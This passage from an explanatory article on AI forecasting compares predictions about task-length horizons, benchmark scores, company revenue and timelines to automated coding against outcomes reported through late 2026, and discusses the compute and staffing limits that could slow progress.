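| 2022 | Yann LeCun of Meta | Missing ability | No model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | Wrong within months |
| 2022 | Villalobos and colleagues | Limited text | High-quality text runs out by 2026 | It has not; the revised date is 2028 |
| December 2024 | More than 1,000 AI researchers | Survey | AI solves a major open maths problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
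| Around the start of 2025 | Respondents in Epoch AI's analysis | Survey | End of 2025: FrontierMath 40%, OSWorld 60%, Cybench 62% | 40.7%, 72.6%, 82% |
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | Task length | 50% horizon of about 6.5 hours in September 2026 (implied) | About 40 hours |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Scenario | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
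| August 2025 | Todd | Benchmark trends | FrontierMath at 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2025 | Most forecasters Todd compared | Survey | 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| 2025 | Superforecasters | Survey | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| 2025 | Whitfill and colleagues | Slower compute growth | One-month horizon in 2033, not 2029 | Open |
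| January 2026 | Cotra | Task length | 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November |
| Early 2026 | *METR time horizons now 10x year* | Limit on reinforcement learning | Slower horizon growth in 2026 or 2027 | No slowdown by November 2026 |
| October 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Chips, money and researchers | Progress slows around 2028–2032 unless AI overcomes the limits | Open |

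Kwa and colleagues did not publish a figure for 2026, so the table extends their seven-month doubling time from the 59-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025. The resulting 2026 figure is too low by a factor of six. At the latest growth rate, models would reach a one-month horizon about a year before the earliest date Kwa and colleagues projected.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

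On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year on software tasks like METR's. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but recent growth looked faster, so Cotra raised her median above the trend to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

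Where the result would fall in this range depended largely on which trend held. A five-hour horizon grows to 16 hours in a year if it doubles every seven months, and to 40 hours if it doubles every four.

In February, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, already half of Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year, which was ten months away. But the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end was barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. The table shows what different true values would have implied for the end of the year.

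| True horizon of Opus 4.6 | End of 2026, doubling every 7 months | End of 2026, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 14 hours | 30 hours |
| 12 hours | 32 hours | 68 hours |
| 66 hours | 178 hours | 373 hours |

Only the lowest value combined with the slower trend gives a result below 24 hours. The measurement was therefore good evidence that the January median was too low, but very poor evidence of the size of the error. Cotra also relied on Opus 4.6's abilities, which included reliably solving four of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

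In March, Cotra raised her guess for the time horizon at the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She also doubted that METR could make tasks hard enough to measure a horizon that long. In May, METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable.

In the latest result from METR's new task suite, Faisal reports a working week (roughly 40 hours) for GPT-6 Astra. This is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. It also fits the February estimate, since 12 hours doubling every four months reaches about 40 in seven months. The comparison is rough because METR changed the suite in between.

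Newer models may do better before the year ends. If Astra's 40 hours is the state of the art in September, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give about 70 hours by the end of December, which is closer to the March guess than to the January median. A forecaster who gives a 20th and an 80th percentile should expect the result to fall outside that range 40% of the time, so one miss would be weak evidence about Cotra's skill.

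### The AI Futures Project's revisions

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, has AI fully automating coding around the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. It describes the course of events its writers considered most likely, though their median dates for these milestones were later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. If a measure took 18 months to rise as far as the scenario had predicted for 12, they scored it at 67% of the predicted pace. Overall, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of that pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. They later raised the 65% to about 75% as more data came in.

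At 65%, the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to late 2028. Before counting AI's help with research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates than this arithmetic gives, because they thought growth in training compute and staff would slow. Naam is much harsher about the scenario, whose 80% horizons are, on Naam's figures, more than 110 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal records. That comparison has the same problems with units of human time as Naam's other ratios.

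The group's forecasts have moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full automation of coding | Start of 2027 (most likely course) | – |
| About the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) | New forecasting model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Faster growth in time horizons |
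| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the forecasters) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

An automated coder is an AI system so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher meets a similar standard for the company's entire research staff. The superhuman AI researcher is the harder milestone, so comparing the dates alone understates the November revision.

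*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four reasons for the April change. METR had released its January task suite, and several new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo then shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

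Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead switched to coding uplift as their preferred guide in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), but their forecast dates hardly changed.

The November revision was based mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that progress had accelerated twofold and that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From these estimates, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold (2 to the power of 0.8). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

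The forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which had a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters also estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

This is a big change to base on one heavily redacted report. If the acceleration were 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at about 1.2-fold, no more than the group had assumed in one of its tests for May.

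The filtered simulations are also hard to reconcile with METR's November tests, in which AI models did worse than people on judgement. In the median simulation, AI's skill at choosing research directions already matched that of a typical human researcher in September 2026. When almost all of a forecasting model's simulations disagree with an observation, the model may be wrong, and the few that agree may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions.

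None of these milestones has arrived, so the revisions show how the group responds to evidence but not yet how accurate its forecasts are. Its preferred dates went from 2027 to late 2029 and back to 2027 within 19 months, so the latest date is likely to change again.

### Todd's scoring and the surveys

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

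Todd's own forecasts were mostly too slow as well. In 2025, Todd expected models to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year early. One reason was that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The other was that Todd underestimated the effect of growth by a constant factor. A score growing this way takes as long to go from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%, but Todd had been expecting something more like 10% to 12% in that time.

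The forecast about time horizons was more accurate. Todd predicted an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly five to nine hours. The horizon implied for GPT-6 Astra is close to that, at 7 to 10 hours.

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. The median forecast from AI researchers in the December 2024 survey was about 28 years too late, and Todd gave only a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027. Todd thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require a new insight. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt made one of the few correct predictions in July 2025, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

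Results also depend on whom a survey asks. The median respondent in Epoch AI's analysis was almost exactly right about FrontierMath at the end of 2025. Yet Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts. Epoch AI's respondents may have followed AI more closely, or OpenAI's announcement of a high score just before their survey may have influenced them.

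Older surveys also have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* finds that 352 AI scientists who predicted the timing of 32 milestones were about right overall. Planned Obsolescence reports that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Both can be true, because milestones reached earlier than predicted and those reached later cancel out in an average. For example, AI was writing school essays by then but could not yet fold laundry.

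The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Subject experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

Some forecasts were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the five prominent predictions it had settled by September. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce that year. Altman was arguably a few months early, since 80,000 Hours reports that many software engineers found coding agents extremely useful by early 2026. Todd treats a delay of that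 length as a small error, so the count is less at odds with Todd's view than it looks. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are also too few to judge company leaders by.

At least one such false alarm concerned time horizons. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. METR did not measure a horizon above eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months later.

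### The limits that forecasters expected

The slowdown in AI progress that many people expected in 2024 did not happen. They thought AI was approaching a scaling wall, meaning that larger training runs were no longer producing much better models. Instead, time horizons began to grow faster, and OpenAI's o1 scored 70% on a test of doctoral-level science where GPT-4 had done little better than guessing. Few of them said how much progress would slow or by when, so their claims are hard to score more precisely.

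A narrower version of the claim is better supported. 80,000 Hours accepts that pretraining runs have grown more slowly since then, but argues that this is because developers found better uses for their compute. Larger runs still seem to help. Anthropic's Mythos was well ahead of the trend on a combination of benchmarks, and the leading explanation is that it had a much larger pretraining run.

Skeptics of AI agents have also revised their views quickly. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take another decade to make agents work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, Karpathy said he had never felt "this much behind as a programmer".

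Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, has also made the most detailed public case for a later slowdown. His 80,000 Hours article argues that growth in investment and research staff will run into limits around 2030. Its first version, from March 2025, predicted that the main sources of progress would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and AI already takes about half of its most advanced capacity. Once AI takes all of it, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total computing power would grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). A tenfold increase would then take about five years, compared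 with about two at the present rate of threefold growth a year.

The supply of researchers is the other constraint. If the research workforce has to double every one to three years to keep up the pace of discovery, companies will eventually run out of talented people to hire. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both compute and staff slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven.

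AI might prevent this by earning enough to pay for much faster expansion of chip factories and power plants. The revenue of the leading AI companies grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. AI systems might also take over enough research to make up for the shortage of people. Todd very roughly estimates a 40% chance that AI transforms society within the next few years, before the limits matter much, but says the estimate could easily change by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

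In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When METR published its judgement tests later that month, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weak results were no surprise, according to Newsroom America.

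The economic evidence fits this view, since Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far. But Todd and most other forecasters predicted this, so it does little to distinguish slow adoption from an early stage of fast adoption. Revenue has grown faster than forecast, and by the end of 2025 AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks, when most forecasters had expected 4%. Organisations are therefore adopting AI somewhat faster than expected.

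### What a good record can show

A successful forecast is evidence against a rival view only if that view implied a different outcome. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a chip shortage will slow AI progress in 2029. Fast progress in 2026 was equally likely with or without that shortage, so the estimate should stay at 50%. The same would be true if the trend continued perfectly until the end of 2028.

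Predictions of an earlier slowdown lose credibility if growth has not slowed. Suppose someone started 2026 with a 50% chance that horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, with every month equally likely. If it had not slowed by the end of November 2026, 11 of the 24 months would have passed, and the chance should fall to about 35%. In practice it should fall by less, because a slowdown that began in the autumn would not be visible yet.

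Todd's list of missed forecasts is also weaker evidence than its length suggests. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning probably explain much of the surprise in mathematics, programming and time horizons, and better models raised revenue. A forecaster who failed to expect that one development would have been wrong about all four. Doing well on many such questions is useful evidence that someone was right about the last few years, but it is close to a single correct forecast.

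Earlier predictions of a limit failed, which is some reason to expect developers to find a way around the next limit. However, they got past the shortage of text and the supposed scaling wall largely by using compute differently, which helps much less when compute itself is scarce.

One way to avoid overclaiming is to state in advance what would count against a projection. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) do this in *The Customer Is the Builder*, which studies whether companies will start to write their own software instead of buying it. They find that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, and they list a longer doubling time as evidence against continued growth in what agents can do. They call their projections an extrapolation, not a forecast of when customers will switch.
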